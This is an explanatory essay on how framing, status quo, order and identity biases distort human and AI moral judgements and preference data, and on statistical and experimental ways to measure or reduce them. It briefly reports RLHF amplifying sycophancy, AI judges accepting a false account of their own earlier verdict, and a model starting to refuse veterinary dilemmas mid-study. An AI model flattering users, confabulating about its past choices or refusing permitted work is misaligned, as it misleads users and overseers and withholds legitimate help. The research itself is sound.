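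If the copies trained on labels from more biased raters have a stronger preference for inaction, raters pass on their bias to the models. If the two sets of labels produce equally biased models, but removing refusals from training makes the bias disappear, recruiting different raters would do little to reduce it.

### Models as respondents and raters

Researchers have proposed using models in place of people in psychology experiments, and developers already use them as judges. Asking a model the same question 10,000 times measures that model's answer very precisely, but it does not replace asking 10,000 people. Huang made over a million calls to models but based the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas.

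Models can also resemble people in ways that don't help. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer 86 per cent of the time, about as consistently as people do when choosing kidney recipients in close cases. But Luna's answers may not change in the same cases as people's, or for the same reasons. People divided about evenly on altruism, while the models answered some questions almost unanimously, which would have hidden the disagreement an opinion survey is meant to find.

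When an AI model judges answers, the wording of its instruction could decide which ones pass. Suppose a model with a 34-point lean towards "no" assesses borderline answers that would otherwise pass half the time. About 33 per cent pass if the developer asks "Is this answer acceptable?", compared with about 67 per cent if the question is "Is this answer unacceptable?" Training the next model on either set of verdicts would teach it a standard that nobody chose. Some AI judges also accept a false account of their own earlier choice, so asking them to confirm a verdict is a poor safeguard.

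Maier argues that asking people how much they like a model's answers isn't enough to find such biases, because each answer can look sensible on its own. Developers also need to compare the model's answers to different wordings of the same question, and to compare the model with people from the population it is supposed to represent. They would have to repeat these checks whenever the service changes, even if the model's name stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing the veterinary dilemmas partway through Huang's research.

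## Mathematical models of a biased judge

To learn values from people's choices, a developer has to assume something about how people err. The usual assumption comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B))

- r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, meaning how good each one is by the standard that raters are supposed to apply. Nobody observes these numbers, and training estimates them from the choices.
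- β (beta) is how reliably raters pick the better answer. At zero they toss a coin, and at very high values they almost never slip.
- logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent.

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5. With β at 1, 62 per cent of raters choose A. With β at 4 the share is 88 per cent, and with β at 0.1 it is 51 per cent. The share stays above half for any positive β. Under the formula, then, raters who choose B must have made random errors, and if most raters choose B, B must be better. As Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi note in *BA-DPO* (2026), this amounts to treating each comparison as a "noisy but unbiased measurement" of the gap in quality.

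### A bias that every rater shares

A shared bias needs a term of its own, *b*, which is positive when the bias favours A and negative when it favours B:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B) + *b*)

Suppose raters compare two rules for a hospital waiting list, A and B, and B is the current rule. On the merits A is better by 0.5, but a status quo effect adds 0.8 in favour of B. With β at 1, the net difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so 43 per cent of raters choose A. A reward model without a term for the status quo effect would score B 0.3 higher than A, however many raters it was trained on.

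The pull of 0.8 is deliberately large. The smallest odds ratio that Xiao and colleagues found for the road safety budget was 2.5, which corresponds very roughly to a pull of 0.46 in each direction. A pull of that size would bring the two hospital rules almost to a tie.

The researcher can measure the pull of the existing rule by presenting A as the existing rule to a random half of the respondents. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

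| Rule in force | Log-odds of choosing A | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 43 per cent |
| A | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 79 per cent |

The average of −0.3 and 1.3 is 0.5, the true difference, and half the distance between them is 0.8, the bias. Pooling everyone's answers works less well. About 61 per cent of respondents choose A, which gives log-odds of 0.43. This ranks the options correctly but underestimates the difference between them. Because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, the default adds 16 percentage points to A's share in one half of the sample but removes 20 in the other.

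Statisticians have used terms like *b* for decades. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) reports that Davidson and Beaver added one in 1977 to account for the order in which people see two options, and compares this effect to a sports team's home advantage. Developers who use AI models as judges also face order effects. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes two ways to correct for them. Developers can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, which resembles pooling, or they can fit a "home advantage" term.

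### What the swap assumes

Swapping the default recovers 0.5 only if being the default adds as much to A as it does to B. If it adds 0.8 to B but only 0.4 to A, perhaps because A is unfamiliar, the average is 0.3. The swap must also change nothing else that matters, such as whether respondents think anyone has tested the rule.

The formula further assumes that the default shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If we drop that assumption and assume only that nobody moves against the default, 43 per cent of people choose A whichever rule is in force, 21 per cent always choose B, and 36 per cent follow the default. Two-thirds of the consistent people prefer A, but the followers' choices don't reveal what they would prefer on the merits, so support for A among the whole public could be anywhere from 43 to 79 per cent. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing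 Effects*, conclude more generally that, under plausible assumptions, researchers can recover the preferences of people who choose consistently. To extend the result to everyone, they need to know how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame.

A researcher can also swap the wrong feature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Suppose half the users support a policy and half oppose it. The ratings will show no overall slant for or against the policy, but the reward model can still learn to favour agreement, because the bias follows each user's opinion. Balancing the two sides of the debate doesn't remove this bias. The developer would have to get ratings of the same answers when users with opposite views ask the question.

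Finally, the feature must be one that should not affect the judgement. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) corrects for factors that are "a priori known to be irrelevant", such as an option's position on the screen. Few people would dispute that screen position is irrelevant, but being the existing rule can matter morally. If patients have planned their treatment around the existing rule, for example, this may give it some real value. Making A the existing rule then gives A that value, and averaging the two versions removes that moral consideration along with any bias.

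There is no neutral swap between harmful action and inaction. A researcher can write one version of a case in which a person dies because someone acts and another in which the same person dies because someone doesn't, then measure the gap between the verdicts. But roughly half of the respondents in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study thought killing was worse than letting die. For them, the two versions are different moral questions, so the average of the answers is not an answer to either.

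### Differences between raters and the bias they have in common

When developers know which rater made each choice, they can give every rater a separate bias term. Ferrara and colleagues did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. They proved that developers can work out from the choices how much more biased one rater is than another, provided that the raters' assignments overlap enough. Developers still can't tell from the choices how biased the raters are as a group.

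Suppose one rater has a bias of 0.8 towards answers signed with a woman's name and another has a bias of 0.2. They would make the same choices if such a signature really made an answer better by 0.2 and their biases were 0.6 and 0. From their choices, we can infer only that their biases differ by 0.6. Someone has to decide how much of the shared preference is a bias, which Ferrara and colleagues call "a normative decision".

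Their experiments show what happens after that decision. They simulated 60 raters who favoured certain names in the signature, then trained a small model that had signed with women's and men's names about equally often. After ordinary DPO it used a woman's name 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent with the bias terms. Across two kinds of name and two models, the correction removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift. The correction works by leaving the model's original habits in place, so any bias the model had before this training would remain. It also removes only the biases the developer lists.

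In a test with 227 real raters who preferred longer answers, the correction removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. It is unclear whether half is the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better and nobody knew how much of the raters' preference was bias.

### Values and errors that fit the same choices

The undetermined group bias is an example of a much broader problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two components: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a woman gives to famine relief whenever she can. Two descriptions fit:

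1. She wants fewer people to starve, and always does what best serves her wants.
2. She wants more people to starve, and always does what worst serves her wants.

Watching her for longer would not help, because both descriptions predict the same act in every situation. Any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always assume a planner that ignores the wants and produces the behaviour.

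Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to reject the second description, even if it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. By that measure, reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost no complexity, since a program that picks the worst option is about as short as one that picks the best.

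Other absurd descriptions may even be simpler than the sensible one. In one, the woman wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants only to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. Each requires only a record of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible description must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For people in general, it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

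This last part of the argument is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The shortest program for the woman's behaviour might work by representing her real wants and errors. The absurd descriptions, which need a record of the behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, but that would still not rule out the reversed description.

Scientists can often tolerate this kind of ambiguity. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories of gravity make identical predictions, either can be used for prediction. The ambiguity matters for values, because an AI system acting on the woman's behalf would feed people if it used one description and starve them if it used the other.

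People nevertheless distinguish values from mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. One example is that being in force does not make a rule better. Given this assumption, the swap in the hospital survey measures a bias, but without it the same numbers fit unbiased people who value continuity.

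Information about how someone reached a decision can help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confidence that he will. She acts the same way in both cases, but an observer who could follow her reasoning might be able to tell which she wants. The observer would still have to interpret each step correctly.

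Intervening can reveal more than watching, but only with assumptions about the form of the bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones succeed. Suppose an option succeeds half the time but the user overlooks a fifth of the successes. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which one they are watching.

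The observer could instead make a chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it because they discount failures that contradict their expectations. Biechy and colleagues prove that this method can identify confirmation bias under certain conditions. It doesn't work for the user who overlooks a fifth of successes, because that user notices every failure, as an unbiased user does.

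### When a known bias is useful

If developers know how people err, the errors can be informative. In the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, people err at random, but more often when the options are close in value, so how often they err indicates the size of the gap. If they never erred, they would choose the better option every time, whether it was slightly better or far better, and their choices would reveal only the order.

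In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that consistent biases can also help reveal preferences. They simulated drivers with four different preferences for speed. Drivers who planned far ahead all merged into traffic similarly, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which preference they had. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. Observing these short-sighted drivers supplied about half the information needed to identify the right preference.

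Chan and colleagues tested different types of irrationality in random decision problems. They found that all but one could make choices more informative than perfect rationality would, if the observer modelled the irrationality correctly. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which is unfortunate for research on moral framing.

Wrong models of the decision-maker did much worse than correct ones. When Chan and colleagues treated biased decision-makers as if their errors were random, their conclusions about what those decision-makers wanted were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the random-error model. All of these decision-makers were simulated, because researchers can check an inference only if they know what someone really wants.

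Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a deliberately adversarial case, in which people deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues also proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if a smoothness condition holds. The condition roughly means that raising the value of an option never makes people choose it less.

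Their experiments support the more hopeful result. They tested simulated biases in navigation tasks and a game about landing a spacecraft, then repeated the game with data from 10 people. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the player became more accurate. This may be less reassuring for moral judgements, because even a proportional error can reverse a close verdict. In the hospital example, the observed log-odds are −0.3. A researcher who assumes a status quo bias of 0.8 will conclude that A is better by 0.5, while one who assumes 0.2 will conclude that B is better by 0.1.

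### Giving suspect choices less weight

Instead of estimating how far a bias shifts each choice, a developer can try to identify the affected choices and learn less from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge how likely it is that the answer a rater chose reflects a bias. They call this probability D_f and use it to set a separate β for each comparison:

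β = logistic(*k*(θ − D_f))

The threshold θ (theta) is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of two experiments, Horter and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 and a *k* of 30. With these values, a choice with a D_f of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D_f of 0.5 gets 0.05 and so has almost no influence on training.

That experiment covered 29 types of bias. Each question had one answer marked as correct and one that reflected the bias. For each question, the researchers created three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, which they then tested on 2,900 new questions.

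| Version of the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 42.4 per cent |
| Ordinary training on the skewed labels | 1.8 per cent |
| Training with a separate β for each comparison | 67.6 per cent |

When labels favoured the biased answer three to one, ordinary training produced a model that gave that answer almost every time. Lowering β equally for all comparisons did not help, as expected, because it treats raters as noisier without changing which answer wins. In the smaller experiment, lowering β for every choice on a suspicious question did not help either, because it discounts the raters who avoided the bias along with those who fell for it.

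The improvement is large, but the method depends heavily on the judge. In the hospital example, suppose the judge gives every vote for B a D_f of 0.5 and every vote for A a D_f of 0.3. With the weights above, the fitted model will prefer A even if only about 5 per cent of raters chose it, so the judge in effect decides the question. The model also overstates the gap. With 43 per cent choosing A, it puts A ahead by about 3.4, when the true figure is 0.5. This error may not matter for a question with one right answer, but it matters a great deal if an assistant has to weigh the fairness of a waiting list against the number of lives it saves.

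The results fit this interpretation. Horter and colleagues report gains of over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, but gains of no more than 1 point for the four on which it was less than 55 per cent accurate. With real raters, there might also be questions on which nobody chose the better answer, and reweighting could not recover it.

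The researchers used known answers to create the biased labels, choose *k* and θ, and score the final model. They also used them to check the judge on 20 examples of each bias, and reversed its scores for biases on which it was consistently wrong. They excluded questions about stereotypes because they considered stereotyping a social rather than a cognitive bias, so the experiment doesn't test the method on prejudice.

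### Moral questions without an answer key

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend this by saying they do so only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the gambler's fallacy, because probability theory supplies the right answer, but not for omission bias, where the dispute is about whether people are making a mistake at all.

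Consistency could substitute for known answers. A developer could choose *k* and θ so that the trained model gives the same verdict when only the victim's race changes. People would have to agree that race should not count, as most of Uhlmann and colleagues' students did, but they would not have to agree about the case itself. Consistency is not enough on its own, because a model that condemns every act would also be perfectly consistent.

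The developer could add cases on which nearly everyone agrees, like the easy pairs in the kidney studies, since a model that disagrees there has probably learned something wrong. But a bias rarely changes the majority verdict on these cases. A threshold that works for them could easily be wrong for close cases, where a small bias can change the verdict.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by raters "known to be unbiased". Developers might find such raters by testing them when the bias is a preference about formatting, but it is harder to see who would qualify on moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that expertise in ethics does not guarantee unbiased judgement, and a panel chosen for rejecting the moral difference between killing and letting die would build that view into the standard.

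The options for filling the gap depend on why the developer asked for the judgements. If raters are only extending the designers' judgement, the designers can write the answers themselves and take responsibility for them. If the aim is to measure public opinion, the public's views about which features should count are a better standard than an AI judge's. If the developer has promised to follow the raters' decision, the raters would have to agree in advance to any rule for discounting their votes.

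## Trials of ways to reduce the biases

Correcting biased labels after collection gets harder as their share grows. When Horter and colleagues raised the ratio of biased to correct labels from 3:1 to 5:1, the accuracy of their reweighted model fell from 67.6 to 53.5 per cent. Collecting less biased answers in the first place would be better, and psychologists have tried several ways of doing so.

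A trial of a remedy for bias should test whether people's answers to two versions of the same question differ less with the remedy than without it. Many trials instead measure whether the remedy makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. This measures a change in their verdicts, which only people who prefer the new verdict would consider an improvement.

### Two cases at once

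Barak-Corren and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to three groups. One group read that a runaway boxcar would kill three workmen unless the participant flipped a switch to send it down a side track, where it would kill one man. Another read that it would kill five unless the participant opened a trapdoor to drop a large man in front of it. The last group faced both emergencies at once, with time to act in only one. Everyone answered the question "What would you do?"

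| Group | Use the side track | Use the trapdoor | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track only | 75.5 per cent | – | 24.5 per cent |
| Trapdoor only | – | 41 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Both at once | 18.1 per cent | 45 per cent | 37.2 per cent |

When people considered the cases separately, they were much more willing to use the side track than the trapdoor, which fits the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. But when people had to choose, few acted on that principle. Most either saved the larger number or refused to kill at all. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who face two conflicting cases look for a rule they can easily state, and that few can state the principle about means and side effects.

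However, combining the problems also changed the choice participants faced. Using the side track left the five men on the other line to die, for a total of six deaths, compared with four if they used the trapdoor. Some participants may have abandoned the side track because it led to more deaths, without reconsidering any principle.

Studies that ask for ratings avoid this difficulty, because rating one option doesn't rule out the other. In *Moral preference reversals*, people rated killing one person directly to save many and killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who saw the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, while people who saw them together rated the indirect killing as worse.

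Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar shift with pairs of cancer programmes. One programme in each pair saved more patients, while the other spared patients an unpleasant symptom. The 49 people who saw both programmes on one page rated the more effective one as more ethical (*d* = 0.49). The 77 who saw them one at a time rated them about equally (*d* = 0.02). The groups were small because about half of the recruits failed a comprehension check, but including everyone gave much the same result.

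The likely reason is that a survival rate means little without another to compare it with, whereas people can judge a migraine on its own. People therefore give numbers more weight when they see the options together. Showing options together had the opposite effect on the gap in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a replication of research on non-moral choices. Ratings of two candidates differed when people saw them separately (*g* = 0.47) but hardly at all when they saw them together (*g* = 0.05). A side-by-side display is therefore another way of framing a question, and it can create a difference or remove one. Raters who choose between two AI answers already see them side by side, so this framing has presumably influenced most preference data.

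### More time and more thought

Telling people to think harder is the simplest remedy. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants in total. Some experimenters encouraged thought with instructions or a delay. Others hindered it by tiring people out, hurrying them or making them memorise something. The comparison group either answered under normal conditions or got the opposite treatment.

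On average, more thought made people very slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several (*g* = 0.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). On an evenly divided question, that means about 51 per cent would choose the sacrifice after more thought, compared with 49 per cent after less. Correcting for publication bias changed the effect to −0.02. One of the larger experiments, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, compared 543 people under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The hurried group chose the sacrifice in 48.6 per cent of dilemmas and the group that waited in 45.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

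These studies tested Greene's theory that deliberation favours consequentialist verdicts. They count against the theory, but they don't show whether deliberation reduces bias. Deliberation could change many individual verdicts in both directions without changing the average.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trial is more relevant because it varied the wording and order of the cases as well as the amount of reflection. Prompting participants to reflect reduced neither the wording effect nor the order effect. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. However, the compulsory pause lasted only 15 seconds, so the result is weak evidence of what a week of thought would do.

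Asking for reasons is not a reliable remedy either, as Uhlmann and colleagues' experiments with names and Wu's with swapped answers suggest.

### Answering in a foreign language

Reading a dilemma in a second language may weaken its emotional force or make people less likely to think of the moral rules they learned as children. Interest in this idea grew after a 2012 study by Keysar and colleagues. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* recounts that the wording of the disease problem influenced people in that study less when they read it in a foreign language.

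*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 91 experiments in which 13,886 people answered in their native language or a second one. Using the second language multiplied the odds of an "unbiased or utilitarian" answer by 1.34. On a question that divides people about evenly, that would raise the share giving such an answer from about 46 to 54 per cent. Results varied so much that the researchers expect similar studies to find odds ratios anywhere from 0.29 to 6.11, so some would find that a second language makes these answers less likely.

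The pooled figure is a poor measure of bias. Moral dilemmas made up 79 per cent of the experiments, and in those the favoured answer was the utilitarian one. For problems like the disease problem, Del Maschio and colleagues counted only answers to the wording about losses. If a second language made people more cautious by the same amount under both wordings, that count would improve without the gap between the wordings shrinking. Their table also appears to swap the two answers for one article, since it lists all 40 people who read the footbridge dilemma in Korean as willing to push the man. If the analysis used those numbers, the pooled effect may be too low.

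Other evidence suggests that using a second language has only a small effect on moral verdicts. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes another meta-analysis, which found an effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it was below the usual threshold for "small". *Meanness trumps language* found no effect among people who had learned both languages early, with an odds ratio of 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18). A company has little reason to expect less biased ratings from people who work in their second language.

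### Not knowing who one will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in it. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested a version of this idea on moral dilemmas. Participants first said what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected, then judged the ordinary dilemma. They were more likely than a comparison group to favour the greater number.

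This happens because, in the footbridge case, someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a one-in-six chance if he isn't. Anyone who wants to live will choose the push. The exercise removes partiality towards any one person, but it also treats the case as a lottery that all six have entered. A deontologist will object that the man on the footbridge never agreed to enter it.

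Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used the veil against self-interest, a bias that is easier to call an error. They recruited 2,508 people for five experiments in which participants played a game about harvesting trees. Each player was grouped with three bots, and some of the four positions produced far more trees than others. Players chose whether an AI assistant would help whoever was worst off or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who were already doing well. Some players chose before they learned their position and the rest chose afterwards.

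Choosing behind the veil made players more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five experiments. The odds ratios were 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest, which had about 890 people each. An odds ratio of 2.6 would, for example, raise support from 38 to 62 per cent.

In the remaining experiment, Weidinger and colleagues labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words such as "most disadvantaged", and the veil had no reliable effect. With only 235 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the first experiment found a large effect with about as many. The veil may therefore reduce self-interest only when the wording makes people think about fairness.

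After the game, the researchers moved every player to a new position and asked them to choose again, to see whether they stood by their choice. In the second experiment, among players who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of the veil group kept that rule, compared with only 30 per cent of the comparison group. Much of this difference could come from who chose the rule originally. Comparison players at the bottom had a selfish reason to choose it, and that reason disappeared when they moved up. Among players who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it, 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the comparison group kept their rule.

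Group deliberation exposes people to information and to each other's arguments. At America in One Room, an event that Stanford researchers helped to run in 2019, about 500 American voters read balanced briefings, questioned experts and discussed issues such as immigration in small moderated groups. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a group that did not attend. But conformity experiments have found that people can also converge by copying one another. To test whether deliberation reduces framing effects, the organisers would have to randomly assign participants one of two wordings of a question, both before and after the discussions, and check whether the gap between the answers to the two wordings had narrowed.

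### Training raters and changing the question

AI developers face a similar problem, because they assume in their formulas that raters judge answers in a particular way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to judge the way a given formula assumes. Participants learned a computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short routes. One formula adds up the points earned along a route. The other measures how far the route falls short of the best possible play, so it penalises a driver who collects a coin but heads away from the destination.

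When people were shown a score for each route, their choices shifted towards whichever formula had produced the scores. Teaching people to calculate the score also had this effect, in a trial with two trained groups and one untrained group of 10 people each. But a closer fit between choices and formula did not always lead to better learning. The rewards inferred from people trained to add up points produced comparatively poor play.

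Training also transferred badly to a new game, where only people who had learned to add up points still followed their formula. The others reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Rewording the question "Which path do you prefer?" was simpler, but it had reliable effects for only some formulas and settings.

All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers knew what a good route was. Moral questions have no such rules, and training raters to apply some teaches them what to value. That suits a company that wants raters to apply its designers' judgement, but it defeats the purpose if the company wants to know what the public thinks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which researchers told 3,603 raters in five countries to follow their own opinions and not an external rubric.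 Because every rater got these instructions, the data can't show how much difference they made. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people often answer differently when they believe an AI system will learn from their answers.

Developers could instead ask for the value or principle behind a choice. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large dataset of separate choices, and that a principle already settles some conflicts between values. But their result with neutral labels suggests that answers about principles can also depend on wording, so these answers need the same checks as verdicts on cases.

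### One question and 400 respondents

None of these remedies reliably removes a bias, so a survey should measure the biases it can't prevent. Suppose a health authority wants to know whether the public thinks hospitals should give scarce dialysis places to the patients most likely to survive (the survival rule) or to those who have waited longest (the queue). It can afford 400 respondents.

1. Mirror the wording. Half of the respondents read that exactly 60 of 100 patients will survive under the survival rule and exactly 50 under the queue. The other half read that exactly 40 and exactly 50 will die.
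2. Swap the default. Half read that hospitals already use the survival rule, and half that they use the queue. Every version adds that a change would affect only new patients, so nobody would lose a place they were counting on.
3. Swap the identity. Every version mentions a man who has waited longest and would lose his turn under the survival rule. Half give him a name that most people associate with black men, and half a name they associate with white men. A pilot study checks that the two names suggest the same social class.
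4. Remove endorsements. The text mentions no expert, party or running total of votes, and doesn't reveal which rule the authority prefers.
5. Ask everyone whether hospitals should use the survival rule, yes or no.
6. Repeat. Two weeks later, 100 respondents chosen at random answer the same version again. They then see both forms of each feature side by side, say whether the difference should count, and give a final verdict or answer "can't decide".

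The three swaps produce eight versions with 50 respondents each. Fifty answers are too few to interpret any single version, since the margin of error is about 14 points. But 200 people see each form of each feature, so every comparison can use all 400 answers. The results might look like this.

| Feature | Support for the survival rule | Gap in points | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: "survive" or "die" | 66 or 40 per cent | 26 | 17 to 35 |
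| Existing rule: survival or queue | 56 or 50 per cent | 6 | −4 to 16 |
| Man's name: white or black | 54 or 52 per cent | 2 | −8 to 12 |

A clear majority of people who read about survivors support the survival rule, while most of those who read about deaths clearly oppose it. Overall support is 53 per cent, with a margin of error of 5 points, so an ordinary poll would show only an evenly divided public.

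Suppose that 12 of the 100 people who answered twice changed their verdict. If they had answered at random, about 50 would have. Most respondents would therefore be consistent when the wording stays the same, and carelessness wouldn't explain the 26-point gap.

The other two gaps do not show that respondents were unbiased. McDonald and colleagues found an average wording effect of about 22 points, which a survey of this size would almost always detect. Their corrected estimate was about 10 points, which such a survey would detect only half the time. The gap for names could also be small because liberals and conservatives were biased in opposite directions, and 400 respondents are too few to check this.

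Three comparisons also give about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when no bias exists. The authority should therefore decide how it will read the results before it collects any answers. These rules would be reasonable:

- Report a majority if support is on the same side of 50 per cent, by more than the margin of error, for both forms of every feature.
- Report "no stable judgement" if the two forms of a feature produce clear majorities on opposite sides and most respondents say that the feature should not count. Report it too if people change their answers on the repeat nearly as often as coin tosses would.
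- If most respondents say that the feature should count, report a separate result for each form.
- Otherwise, report the ranges and say that the survey was too small to settle the matter.

The public can be evenly split and still have stable judgements. This would be the case if support were close to 50 per cent in every version and nearly everyone repeated their answer. Showing this convincingly would take more than 400 people.

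Some tests of AI models already use a similar rule. In *EigenBench* (2025), an AI judge compares two answers in both orders, and the researchers record a tie if it prefers a different answer each time. But declaring ties too readily can lose information. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counts a tie as such a loss when human raters agree that one answer is better.

Human preference data usually has the opposite fault. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that few such datasets let people record indifference, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded the answer "can't tell" from their data. A developer can label a pair as half a vote for each answer, but this trains the reward model to treat the two as equally good. The dialysis survey instead found a preference that reverses with the wording. It would be better to leave such a question out of the training data or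 collect answers to it in another way.

### Who decides which differences to cancel

Choosing what to swap is a moral decision. Averaging over the two defaults overrides respondents who think an established rule deserves some loyalty, and averaging over the two wordings overrides those who think survivors and deaths call for different attitudes. The display can also steer the result. Lemli and Landy point out that a clinic could show treatments one at a time to draw attention to suffering, or together to draw attention to survival. They add that there may be no way to know which method reveals a person's "true" preference, if one exists.

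One reply is to let respondents decide whether their own inconsistencies should stand, as in the last step of the dialysis survey. Someone who says that the wording should not matter then gives a single verdict, while someone who says that the default should matter keeps a different verdict for each default. Each decision applies only to that person's own answers, so a majority cannot overrule everyone else.

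But the comparison may change people's minds for a bad reason. When Barak-Corren and colleagues combined the two emergencies, support for using the side track fell from 75.5 to 18.1 per cent, perhaps partly because people could not put the relevant principle into words. Respondents should therefore be able to say that two cases differ even if they can't explain why. Some will use that answer to protect a prejudice, and if the difference is the man's race, the authority will still have to decide whether to accept it.

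The other reply is to publish the answers to each version alongside the adjusted figures and the reasons for adjusting them, so that readers who reject an adjustment can ignore it. This works well for a poll. An AI company still has to choose which labels to train on, but releasing both sets of labels would let outsiders train a second model and see how much the choice matters.

Making no adjustment doesn't avoid the problem. If the health authority had used only the wording about deaths, it would have reported that 60 per cent of the public opposed the survival rule, and the official who drafted the question would have decided the result without knowing it.
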